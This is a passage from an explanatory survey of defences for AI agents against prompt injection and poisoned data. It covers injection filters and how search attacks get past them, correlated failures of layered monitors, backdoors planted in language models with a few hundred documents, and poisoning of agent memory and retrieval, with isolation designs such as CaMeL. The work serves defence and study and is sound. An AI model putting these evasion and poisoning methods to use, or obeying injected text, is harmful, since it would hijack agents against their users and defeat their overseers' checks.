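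Some detectors only flag a suspicious document, and the agent software then blocks it or asks a person about it. Others, often called filters, delete the suspicious passage and pass on the rest. With a good filter, Mara's agent could still summarise the newsletter without receiving the hidden instruction to forward her bank's message.

### Tramèr's reduction

Researchers who had failed to make classifiers robust turned to detectors, because noticing that an image has been tampered with seems easier than working out what it originally showed. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, found that the ten detectors they studied relied on supposed differences between attacked and natural images that attackers could avoid. Many of the detectors failed even when the attacker didn't know about them.

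*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a general reason to doubt such detectors. In its proof, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an image. It is robust on an image x up to distance ε if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every changed image within ε of x. Tramèr shows how to turn any such detector into a classifier that never rejects and is robust up to ε/2.

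Suppose x is a photograph of a stop sign, and an attacker changes it by at most ε/2 to get x̂. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that image.

The search always finds an image, because the original photograph x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. Any image the search finds is also within ε/2 of x̂, so it is within ε of x. The detector never gives a wrong label within that distance of x, so the label must be "stop sign".

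Nobody can carry out the search in practice for a neural network, so the robust classifier exists only in theory. Tramèr argues that the result still matters because the new classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and a lack of data seemed to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. Larger training runs have since produced better CIFAR-10 classifiers, which weakens this argument a little. But those runs also used far more data, and Tramèr's construction needs its extra computation when classifying inputs, not during training.

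The reduction helps check whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible, but it doesn't prove that any particular detector fails. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector was claimed to have 75% robust accuracy against changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to 2.9. If that were true, a slow classifier would have 75% robust accuracy up to 1.45, where the best known classifier had only 30%. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Most of their inventors had tested them only against fixed attacks.

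Certified defences fit the theory well, and weak attacks can't inflate their figures. A certified classifier reached 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with pixel changes capped at 4, and a certified detector reached 37% with a cap of 8.

### Which premises hold for text

The proof requires a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Text has such measures, like the number of tokens inserted, deleted or replaced. Stickers on a road sign are a worse fit, because researchers usually measure a sticker by the size of the patch it covers, and two small patches in opposite corners don't add up to one small patch. Tramèr notes that his proof doesn't cover such patches.

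The proof's other premises fit text less well. The proof starts from a clean original that the detector accepts, and it assumes that the right answer is the same for all nearby inputs. As with certificates, the problem is that an attacker's email has no clean original and that changing one word can alter the right response. An agent's task also has many acceptable answers. So the reduction doesn't show that filters for agents must fail.

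A simpler argument that needs no search does apply to agents. If a filter removed every injection and nothing else, putting it in front of an ordinary model would produce an agent that resists prompt injection. A claim to have a nearly perfect filter therefore deserves the same scrutiny as a claim to have nearly solved prompt injection.

In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) compare attackers and defenders with different amounts of computing power. They prove that every learnable classification task has either an attack that fools all defenders with up to roughly the square root of the attacker's resources, or a defence that withstands all attackers with up to roughly the square root of the defender's. They also construct a task with many valid answers that has neither when the gap in resources is slightly narrower. In the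 same setting, a defender who does extra computation after receiving the input can outperform every defender who publishes a fixed model.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that filters for harmful prompts and outputs face severe computational barriers. These results depend on cryptographic assumptions. They concern the worst case and don't measure how often a real attacker could get an email past a real filter.

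### PromptArmor: asking an ordinary model

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an off-the-shelf language model as the filter. When a tool returns an email or a web page, the agent software first sends the text to this guard model to check for an injection. If the guard model detects one, it also copies out the injected passage. The software then finds that passage in the original text, deletes it and gives the agent the rest. Because the guard model often copies spaces or punctuation slightly wrong, the software searches for the same words in the same order and allows any characters between them.

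On the AgentDojo benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the agent's model and no defence, at least one of four standard attacks succeeded in 54.5% of cases. When GPT-4.1 also served as the guard, none of the attacks succeeded. The guard missed 0.13% of the contaminated tool results and raised false alarms on 0.56% of the clean ones. Under attack, the agent completed 72.0% of user tasks with the guard and 64.3% without it, because the attacks no longer diverted the guarded agent. Shi, Zhu and colleagues don't report how many tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, which is how most people would use it most of the time.

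Error rates depend heavily on the choice of guard model. GPT-3.5 did not recognise the term "prompt injection" and missed 60% of contaminated results. Adding a definition to its prompt cut the misses to 16% but raised false alarms from almost zero to 11%. A very small Qwen model raised false alarms on 63% of clean results. When it reasoned first, it missed 76% of contaminated results instead.

For an adaptive test, Shi, Zhu and colleagues used AgentVigil, a program that generates new attack templates and keeps those that work. Its five best templates against the defended agent succeeded in 0.34% of cases. When the researchers removed the defence, the same templates succeeded in 37% of cases, while templates that AgentVigil had developed against the undefended agent succeeded in 70%. The search against the defended agent had apparently made the attacks worse, which suggests that AgentVigil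 got too little useful feedback from that agent. The result is therefore weak evidence that a better search would fail.

### DataFilter: training a model to delete injections

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained a filter specifically for this job. It is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that takes the user's instruction u and the untrusted data x as input, and outputs a clean copy of the data. Training minimises

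−log p( x_clean | u, x ),

so the model learns to make the correct clean copy as probable as possible.

The filter's training data came from about 19,000 ordinary examples, each with an instruction and some text to apply it to. Wang and colleagues kept a clean version of each example, to teach the filter to leave harmless text alone, and made three attacked versions by inserting an instruction from another example. They put the inserted text at the start in 20% of cases, at the end in another 20%, and at a random point in the rest. Early versions tended to make up an ending for the text after deleting an injection, so the researchers cut some examples short to teach the filter to stop where the text stops.

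The filter needs the user's instruction because harmless data often contains commands. For example, one email in the AgentDojo benchmark is a to-do list. A version trained without the user's instruction stopped every attack on AgentDojo by deleting anything that looked like an instruction, including the to-do items.

Wang and colleagues compared DataFilter with other defences, using GPT-4o as the agent's model in the standard tests. The original PromptArmor code wasn't available, so the PromptArmor row is for their own reconstruction, which uses a reworded prompt. PromptGuard is a small detector from Meta. All figures are percentages on AgentDojo.

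| Defence | Success of the best standard attack | Success of the search attack | Utility without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 100 | 81.4 |
| PromptGuard | 35.7 | 94 | 71.1 |
| PromptArmor (reconstructed) | 2.5 | 93 | 72.2 |
| DataFilter | 1.2 | 83 | 79.4 |

DataFilter reduced utility by only 2 percentage points, and added less than $0.0005 and 0.6 seconds per task. PromptArmor reduced utility by 9 points, which is surprisingly large for a filter with a reported false alarm rate under 1%. Wang and colleagues say PromptArmor sometimes removed harmless content, although their rewording of its prompt may have contributed.

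Wang and colleagues report two kinds of adaptive test of DataFilter. The first uses injections written to target the filter, such as a message that greets DataFilter by name and tells it to output the attacker's instruction as clean data. These succeeded at most 1% of the time. The second is the search attack in the table, the kind that Nasr and colleagues used to break most published filters. Chawin Sitawarin, who is not one of the paper's authors, provided those results. Many of the successful injections were disguised as a necessary step in the user's task, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that DataFilter can't stop strong attacks of this kind.

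### Text that fools both models

An injection that looks like a necessary step can fool the filter for the same reason it fools the agent. Both are language models trained on similar text, and both have to judge whether the step belongs to the task. This is correlated failure, in which one layer tends to miss the same cases as the layer before it.

The models don't have to fail together every time. In the PromptArmor tests, GPT-4.1 obeyed many injections when it was the agent and recognised nearly all of them when it was the guard. But developers often assume that the layers fail independently, so that a 10% miss rate for each means 1% for both. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives the exact formula for two layers that check the same input:

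P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) ).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. If ρ is zero, only the product p₁p₂ remains.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how much errors overlap between checks on an agent's proposed actions, such as deleting a database. Of the 1,119 actions in the test, 560 should have been blocked. Two language models each missed 10.5% of these 560. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases. The actual figure was 5.2%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43 between their errors. Using models from different companies gave no clear improvement.

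Combining a language model with 174 fixed text patterns worked much better than using either alone. The patterns missed 13.4% and the model missed 10.5%, but together they missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. However, the patterns missed 53% on a set of mostly cloud-computing actions that they weren't written for.

The correlation between models is partly because some dangerous actions are hard for any checker to recognise. Yang estimates that this explains between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on the method. The test also had no adaptive attacker. An attacker who can search will look for inputs that every layer misses, as Zhan and colleagues did when they tuned strings to hijack an agent and evade its detector at the same time.

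A detector can also look for signs of a hijacking instead of reading the text. *AgentShield* (2026) gives the agent decoy tools that no legitimate task needs, so a call to one suggests that an attacker has taken over. Of 48 attacks designed to avoid the decoys, 43 hijacked GPT-4o-mini, and the system detected all 43. GPT-5-mini refused every attack, so its results provide no evidence about the decoys. With so few cases, the true miss rate could still be about 7%, and the attacks were written in advance rather than found by a search. An injection that needs only the genuine email tool also might not make the agent call a decoy.

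### A hundred false alarms for each real one

Suppose a company's agents read 10,000 documents a day, and one of them is hostile. The company's detector catches 99% of hostile documents and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. On an average day it produces

- 1 × 0.99 ≈ 1 true alarm
- 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false alarms.

Only about 1% of the alarms are real, even though the detector catches 99% of attacks and passes 99% of legitimate documents. Checking every alarm by hand, at three minutes each, takes five hours a day. If the software blocks every flagged document instead, the company loses 100 legitimate documents a day. A filter that deletes only the suspicious passage does less damage, but it may delete a request that a colleague wanted the agent to act on.

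The company would need a false alarm rate of 0.01% to get one false alarm for each true alarm. Confirming that rate requires testing the detector on about 30,000 harmless documents without a false alarm, by the same rule of thumb that gives 3 in 500 for a list of 500. The documents also have to resemble the company's own.

Existing detectors can do much worse than the one in the example. *AgentRedBench* (2026) tested several on tool results from business software, using attacks subtler than the usual "ignore previous instructions". Llama Guard 3, PromptGuard 2 and WildGuard each caught at most 1.5% of the attacks. A detector from ProtectAI caught 9.8%, but flagged 13.6% of real harmless results, so a result it flagged was slightly less likely to be hostile than one picked at random. A detector trained on the benchmark's own attacks caught nearly all of them with no false alarms on the real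 harmless results, so detection can work when the attacks are familiar.

### Limiting attempts and following up alarms

A detector helps most against the search attacks that defeat filters, because those attacks need many attempts. Suppose each email from an attacker has a 1% chance of hijacking the agent unnoticed and a 90% chance of raising an alarm. If nobody acts on the alarms, the attacker's chance of success within 100 emails is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the first alarm permanently blocks the sender, the attacker succeeds only if a hijacking comes before any alarm, and the chance of that is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.90), or about 1.1%.

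Blocking on the first alarm would also lock out 100 innocent senders a day in the earlier example. The company could wait for three alarms from the same sender, but this raises the attacker's chance to about 3.3%. An innocent person who sends ten emails would then have roughly a 1 in 9,000 chance of being blocked, if false alarms were independent. False alarms often aren't independent, since a newsletter that repeats a phrase the detector flags could trigger one every week.

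These calculations also assume that the attacker can't open new accounts, or test the attack on their own account before sending Mara the finished version. To catch such tests, the provider would have to log and investigate alarms on the attacker's account too, which it can't do if the attacker tests on a private copy of the filter. DataFilter, for example, is free to download.

A detector's apparent performance can also depend on how people follow up on its flags. One model Yang tested sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person for review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those counted as caught and 9.8% if they didn't. The lower rate applies only where someone reads the review queue and stops the actions in time.

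A day without alarms could mean that nobody attacked or that the detector missed every attack. A company can plant test injections among the real documents to check that the detector still works. This gives a reliable catch rate for the planted attacks, but not for attacks designed to get past that detector.

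## Poisoned data: from training sets to agent memory, retrieval and tools

A detector has to recognise hostile text when it arrives, but poisoned data can do harm much later. A classifier trained on it misbehaves in use. An agent can save it in its memory (the text or records it stores in one session and reads in later ones) and act on it weeks afterwards. Researchers have studied poisoned classifiers since the early attacks on spam filters and can now prove some limits on the damage. Part of that work also applies to the data agents store and look up.

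### How attackers beat outlier removal

People who train classifiers have several defences against poisoning. A provenance check records each training file's source and its checksum, a short number computed from the file's contents. If someone later changes the file, its checksum no longer matches the recorded one. Outlier removal, also known as sanitisation, deletes examples that look different from the rest of their class. Robust training limits how much a few bad examples can change the model.

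After training, the developer can also search the model for a backdoor, for instance by looking for an unusually small patch that makes the model assign images of every class to one class. This is harder with a language model, because the trigger could be any phrase or even a style of writing.

Outlier removal seems promising because a poisoned example has to differ from clean ones to change what the classifier learns. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five versions in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. Each gives every training example an anomaly score and deletes the highest-scoring ones, such as the top 5% of each class. One version scores an example by its distance from the average of its class, and another by its distance from its fifth-nearest neighbour.

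None of the older attacks they tried got past these defences, so they designed new ones. To beat the nearest-neighbour version, they placed the poisoned examples close together so that each had several poisoned neighbours. To beat the class-average version, they searched for the most damaging examples that stayed within the deletion threshold. Adding only 3% poisoned data raised the error rate of a spam filter from 3% to 24% and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%.

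These were simple linear classifiers, and the attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure. Few real attackers would know all that. The result still shows that a group of poisoned examples can do a lot of damage even if each one looks normal. Koh and colleagues also found that regularisation, a common way to limit the influence of any single example, can make poisoning worse because it leaves the model less able to fit a few odd examples separately from the rest.

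### Partition-and-vote certificates

Another defence limits the effect of poisoned data that gets into the training set. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training data into groups, train a separate model on each group, and combine the models' predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a group using only that example's contents, so adding a poisoned example doesn't move any others and can change only one model's vote.

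Suppose 250 models vote on a photograph. "Stop sign" gets 160 votes, "speed limit" gets 60, and the other 30 go to various classes. The worst that one poisoned example can do is move a vote from "stop sign" to "speed limit", which cuts the lead by 2. After 49 poisoned examples, the vote is at worst 111 to 109, and the answer is still "stop sign". A fiftieth could produce a tie. In general, if the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the answer can't change as long as the number m of added or removed examples satisfies

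2m < n₁ − n₂.

Altering one example can affect two models, because the rule may assign the new version to a different group. The same vote is therefore safe against only 24 altered examples.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the certificate also covers backdoors, provided the trigger doesn't work on models trained without poisoned data.

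The drawback is that each model is trained on only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi report these results for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. The training times are totals for one chip, but the models can be trained in parallel.

| Number of models | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Added or removed images that at least half of test images can withstand | Total training time |
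|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 | 75 minutes |
| 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 | 145 minutes |
| 1,000 | 23% | 45% | None, since accuracy is below half | 300 minutes |

An ordinary network labels about 95% of these images correctly, so even the 50-model version loses about 25 percentage points of accuracy to withstand 9 poisoned images in 50,000. The method does much better on handwritten digits, which a model can learn from very few examples. With 1,200 models, it labelled 96% of digits correctly, and for half of the test images the label would stay the same even if an attacker added or removed 448 images in the training set of 60,000.

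The defence also does better when the attacker can change only the labels. All the models can then learn from all the images without using their labels, and each needs only a few labels of its own. In this setting, 1,000 models reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the predictions for half of the test images could withstand 392 changed labels.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends partition-and-vote by using each example to train several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples to make an accurate prediction, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If this is right, partition-and-vote is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, and most further progress would have to come from models that learn from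 fewer examples rather than from better voting.

### Large language models and 250 documents

Developers train large language models on text from the public web, where attackers can also publish. Researchers used to express the attacker's share of this text as a percentage, such as 0.1%. That made large models look safer, because 0.1% of a larger training set is more text than most attackers could plant.

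In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that the percentage of training data that was poisoned mattered much less than the number of poisoned documents. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

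The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The number of poisoned documents also mattered most in smaller tests of other behaviours, such as switching from English to German or obeying harmful requests when the trigger was present. In one of these tests, using 100 times as much clean data made little difference.

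Souly and colleagues didn't test backdoors that make an agent take harmful actions, such as forwarding a user's bank emails when a particular phrase appears. This behaviour is much more complex than producing gibberish and might need more poisoned data. The researchers also didn't test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The largest model in the study is small by current standards.

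Even so, the result makes partition-and-vote impractical for commercial language models. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, the method needs a lead of 500 votes, and therefore at least 500 models. With 500 models, the vote would have to be almost unanimous, and each model would train on about 0.2% of the text, which would leave it too weak for any company to sell.

Filtering may be more practical for training data than for an agent's email. A training set of 260 billion tokens contains roughly 260 million documents if they average 1,000 tokens each. A filter that wrongly deleted 1% of them would remove 2.6 million documents. A developer could probably do without those, but Mara needs the one message from her manager. If the filter also caught 90% of the 250 poisoned documents, 25 would remain, well below the 100 that failed. But an attacker who knew this could publish 2,500 instead, or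 write documents that the filter doesn't catch.

### Who can write the data, and what deletion achieves

Agents read several kinds of stored text that an attacker can poison without access to the model's training. One is the tool description, which the tool's publisher writes to explain what the tool does and how to call it.

| Poisoned data | Who can write it | When the harm appears | What deletion does |
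|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone whose web pages the developer collects, or a contractor who writes examples | After training, often only when a trigger is present | Nothing for a finished model, which needs retraining or further training |
| Agent memory | Anyone whose text the agent reads, or any user if several users share a memory | In a later session that retrieves the entry | Stops the harm only if it removes every copy and summary |
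| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can publish or edit a page that the search covers | When a question brings up the document | Prevents future retrieval, but leaves anything the agent saved from the document |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's publisher, or someone who takes over the publisher's account | When the agent software loads the description | Removes the text, but doesn't undo what the agent or tool has already done |

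Memory can turn a one-time mistake into a lasting one. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory might save the claim as the user's preference and forward every later invoice, long after the email has dropped out of its prompt.

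Tool descriptions most resemble ordinary software, so the old provenance checks apply to them most directly. Agent software can store a checksum of the description that a user approved and refuse to load a changed version. This stops a publisher from getting a harmless tool approved and then adding hostile instructions. The same check works for skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes code that people publish for agents to load.

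But a matching checksum doesn't show that the first version was safe, and it doesn't help the agent choose between tools. The misleading tools that Yeon and colleagues tested, for example, could all have had valid checksums. A checksum of the description doesn't detect changes to the program behind it, so the software also has to pin the code to a specific version. Users can't check which version is running if the tool is on the publisher's own server.

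### Attacks on agent memory

Many memory systems look up relevant entries by embedding, here a list of numbers that represents a whole text. They retrieve the entries whose embeddings are nearest to that of the user's request. *AgentPoison* (2024) describes an attack on this step. The attacker plants a few records in an agent's memory or knowledge base, then uses a search program to find a trigger phrase that brings the embedding of any request containing it close to those of the planted records. Requests without the phrase retrieve ordinary records. According to *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help* (2026), the attack worked at least 80% of the time with less than 0.1% of the records poisoned. However, the attacker must be able to write to the store directly, and someone must use the trigger phrase in a request.

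*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduces MINJA, an attack that any ordinary user can carry out on an agent that saves past requests as examples and shares them among users. Suppose a hospital's agent looks up patient records, and an attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. The attacker asks about patient A and adds a note claiming that A's data is now stored under B's number. The agent looks up B and saves the exchange. The attacker repeats the question with shorter and shorter notes, so the saved examples look increasingly normal. When a doctor later asks about patient A, the agent may retrieve these examples and look up B instead.

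In a re-test, MINJA succeeded far less often when the agent's memory already held genuine entries. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, ran the attack on a medical-records agent. With an empty memory, it succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on a small Llama model. When the memory started with six genuine entries, two of them about the targeted patient, the rates fell to 6.67% and zero.

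The likely reason is that this agent retrieves the three past requests whose spelling is closest to the new one, and a genuine request that mentions only patient A is closer to the doctor's question than a poisoned one that mentions both patients. It's unclear how far the result generalises, because the test used only one pair of patients and two old, small models, and a different retrieval method could rank the entries differently.

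Yang and colleagues ran a broader test with newer models. They joined tasks from AgentDojo into sequences of up to 60 sessions and added attack text to a single tool result, usually in the first session. In later sessions, the text could reach the agent only through memory. They compared five memory systems, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent's model. For the optimised attacks, another model repeatedly revised the text in a practice environment. The table gives the percentage of later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

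| Memory system | Ordinary attack text | Optimised attack text | Memory already full of harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0 | 44.0 | 4.7 |
| Graphiti | 7.8 | 9.3 | 1.5 |
| Letta | 15.3 | 46.3 | 0 |
| Mem0 | 7.9 | 21.0 | 2.6 |
| Memora | 20.4 | 29.8 | 5.3 |

The sequences behind the last column mixed several kinds of task, which lowers the rates somewhat. But when Yang and colleagues ran mixed sequences without the earlier conversations, the attack succeeded more often on every system, so a full memory seems to give some protection, though not enough. The attack's 5.3% success rate on Memora is an average over tasks, and the attacker succeeded at least once in 45% of Memora's sequences.

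The systems differed mainly in what they retrieved. In the tests with ordinary attack text, Graphiti stored the poison in nearly every run but retrieved it for only a third of later tasks, because it returns short facts about how things are related instead of the original text. This protection was probably accidental.

When an agent obeyed a poisoned entry, the memory system often saved a record of what the agent had done, which created a new poisoned entry. Deleting the original would have left these new entries in place. With optimised attacks, at least one of them was retrieved in 37% to 63% of the later tasks that retrieved any poison.

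### Screening and ranking memories

Yang and colleagues left defences to future work, but others have tested some. One defence is to screen text before saving it, much like removing outliers from training data. Karunanidhi (2026) tested this in *Utility Under Attack* on Aegis, his own company's memory system. The screening caught 83% of indirect prompt injections and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless texts that contained suspicious words.

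He then poisoned the memory with plain false statements. In one example, the user had 20 Spotify playlists and the false entry gave the number as 15. The entries contained no instructions or triggers and were not optimised, and the screening let all 360 of them through. When poison made up 1.2% of the memory, the agent's accuracy on a standard set of questions fell from 85% to 30%. A full memory gave little protection here, because the attacker knew the questions and worded the false statements to match them.

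Karunanidhi argues that a better screening program wouldn't solve this, because nothing in the sentence "you have 15 playlists" shows that it is false. To reject it, the program would already need to have the correct number.

Aegis also has a second defence, which ranks entries by both relevance and source. Simplified, an entry's score is

a·s + b·t,

where s is its similarity to the question, t is the trust level of its source, and a and b are fixed weights. An untrusted entry outranks a trusted one if its advantage in similarity is greater than (b/a) times its disadvantage in trust. With the weights that Aegis shipped with, this threshold was 0.175. The poisoned entries gained 0.32 in similarity just from being worded like the question, so the defence made no measurable difference.

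Raising the weight on trust moved the threshold to about 0.54. This increased accuracy from 32% to 70% when most of the untrusted entries were harmless and the answers came from trusted ones. But when the answers came from untrusted sources, the system retrieved none of the right evidence for any of 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%. An email agent would face this problem constantly, because most of what Mara asks about comes from other people's emails. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many retrieved entries can come from untrusted sources instead of lowering their scores, but he hasn't built this. His results come from one product, although he has little reason to exaggerate its failures.

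Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues had similar trouble with defences that give each entry a trust score. The system rejected every entry when they set the threshold too high and missed subtle attacks when they set it too low.

Source labels can also get lost when an agent summarises a web page. The agent may save "the user wants invoices forwarded" without recording that the claim came from the page. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes using the platform's own record of an entry's source, rather than the summary's wording, to decide what the entry may authorise. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help* reports that trust scores based on wording are easy to fool, because an injection that sounds confident gets a high score.

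Some memory defences rarely interfere with ordinary use. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four of them on ordinary conversations with no attack present. A list of eight suspicious text patterns blocked nothing. A source check also blocked nothing, because every message counted as the user's own. A language model that looked for anomalies blocked 9 of 2,250 messages. The fourth defence had a model judge each memory again when the agent retrieved it. It withheld at least one memory from 15% of questions, and a blind review found no good reason for 48 of 50 sampled decisions to withhold a memory.

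None of the four defences measurably reduced the accuracy of the answers, but Bhowmik used only five conversations and could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. Together, the defences increased the number of tokens processed by 4.5%. The study didn't measure how well they protect against attacks, and a list of eight patterns would not stop a false number of playlists.

### Voting over retrieved documents

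Partition-and-vote works better on retrieved documents than on a language model's training data, because the software can run one model several times, each time on different documents, instead of training hundreds of models. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up relevant passages and adds them to a model's prompt. Its system, RobustRAG, normally retrieves 10 passages and has the model either answer the question from each one separately or reply that the passage doesn't contain the answer.

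For multiple-choice questions, the software then counts votes. Suppose one of the 10 passages is hostile, and the other nine give five votes for Mount Everest, three for K2 and one "I don't know". The hostile passage can add one vote for K2, but Everest still wins 5 to 4. When the answers are free text, the software counts the keywords in them, drops the rare ones, and has the model write a final answer from the rest. A hostile passage can't gain more influence by repeating a word, because the software counts each keyword only once per answer.

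The guarantee is a lower bound on the quality of the answer to one question, given a stated number of hostile passages. It holds whatever those passages contain and wherever they rank in the search results, even if the attacker knows the whole system. With one hostile passage in 10, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee correct answers to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of short-answer questions.

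The protection reduced accuracy little, if at all, in most of the question-answering tests. On one set of short-answer questions, RobustRAG got 71% right with no attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG, and a guarantee covered 38% of the questions. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG. The tests used only 100 questions per set and small models from 2023, so the exact figures are out of date, but the proof doesn't depend on the model.

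Like the earlier vote over random selections of an agent's notes, this guarantee holds only if the number of hostile texts is limited. It fails if half of RobustRAG's passages are hostile. Assuming such a limit is reasonable for a web search, where an attacker would struggle to take over most of the top 10 results. It is less reasonable for agent memory, where one poisoned email can lead the agent to write further poisoned entries itself.

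Voting also suits facts better than actions. Many web pages name the same highest mountain, but there are often several good ways to complete a task. Suppose Mara asks her agent to move a meeting and tell everyone the new time. One run of the model might change the calendar first, and another might check when the guests are free. A vote on the first step could split between these plans even though both are fine. Separate votes on each step could combine parts of different plans, so that the agent emails everyone before settling on a time. Xiang and colleagues leave even factual questions to future work when the answer requires combining several passages.

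Many of an agent's tasks also depend on a single source. If only Tom's email gives the new meeting time, it gets one vote, the same as a hostile email would. A voting scheme that is safe against any one hostile email must therefore also ignore Tom's, unless there is other evidence that his can be trusted, such as a reliable record of who sent it.

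## Isolation and information-flow control

A reliable record of who wrote a piece of text can protect a vote, and software outside the model can also use it to decide which actions that text may influence. Adversarial training and detectors are meant to stop injections from fooling the model, while isolation limits what the model can do when some succeed anyway.

This assumption fits the evidence on repeated attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, in which an adaptive attacker succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

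Research on classifiers offers little guidance here, because a classifier only returns a label, and engineers can restrict the machine that uses the label without changing the classifier. The methods for agents come from computer security, where people have long had to run programs they don't fully trust.

### Privileges, flows and labels

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions it needs for its current job. Saltzer and Schroeder included it in their principles of computer security in 1975. When a user asks an email agent for a summary, the agent doesn't need to send anything, so the software can withhold the sending tool.

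Withholding tools is sometimes too coarse a defence, because tools that seem harmless can be used together to do harm. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe an assistant that tidies a user's files with only two commands, one for finding files and one for moving them. An injection could make the assistant find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

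Finer control requires separating control flow from data flow. Control flow is which actions the agent takes, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow is how values, such as a name or the text of a document, pass from one action to the next. If Mara asks her agent to email today's schedule to Tom, the control flow is to read the calendar and then send an email, and the schedule is the data. An injection could attack the control flow by making the agent delete her inbox, or the data flow by changing a meeting time in the email.

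To control data flow, the software attaches a source label to each value, recording where it came from. Many systems also record who may read it. When the agent combines two values, the result gets the restrictions of both. Suppose Mara, Tom and Priya may read a set of meeting notes, but only Mara and Tom may read a salary table. The permitted readers of a summary of both are

{Mara, Tom, Priya} ∩ {Mara, Tom} = {Mara, Tom}.

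If either document came from an untrusted source, the summary is untrusted too.

Information-flow control uses such labels to enforce rules on where data may go and which actions it may influence. A program outside the model, called a reference monitor, checks each action against the rules. Narisetty and colleagues list three traditional requirements: the monitor must check every action, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify. A second language model acting as judge would not meet the last requirement.

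### CaMeL on one task

Suppose Mara asks her agent to "send the notes to the person named in them". The notes are in a shared document that gives Priya's name and email address. An ordinary agent would add the document to its prompt, where a hidden instruction to forward Mara's bank email could influence everything the agent did next.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the notes away from the model that chooses the actions. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide the work between two language models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, describes how it works. A planning model receives Mara's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. For this task, the program would do roughly the following:

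1. Read the document and store it as "notes".
2. Ask the quarantined model for the email address in "notes" and store the answer as "recipient".
3. Send "notes" to "recipient".

The planning model writes all three steps before any software opens the document. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then carries them out. In step 2 it gives the notes to the quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return text. The planning model never sees the notes or the answer.

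The hidden line about the bank email may still fool the quarantined model, but that model can't call a tool, and no step in the program opens the bank email. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's actions stay within a plan based only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can still affect which branch of the plan the agent takes. If the program has the agent ask Mara when the notes don't name anyone, an attacker can trigger that question by deleting Priya's name from them.

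### An attack on the name

An attacker who can edit the notes can replace Priya's address with their own, and the unchanged program will send the notes to the attacker.

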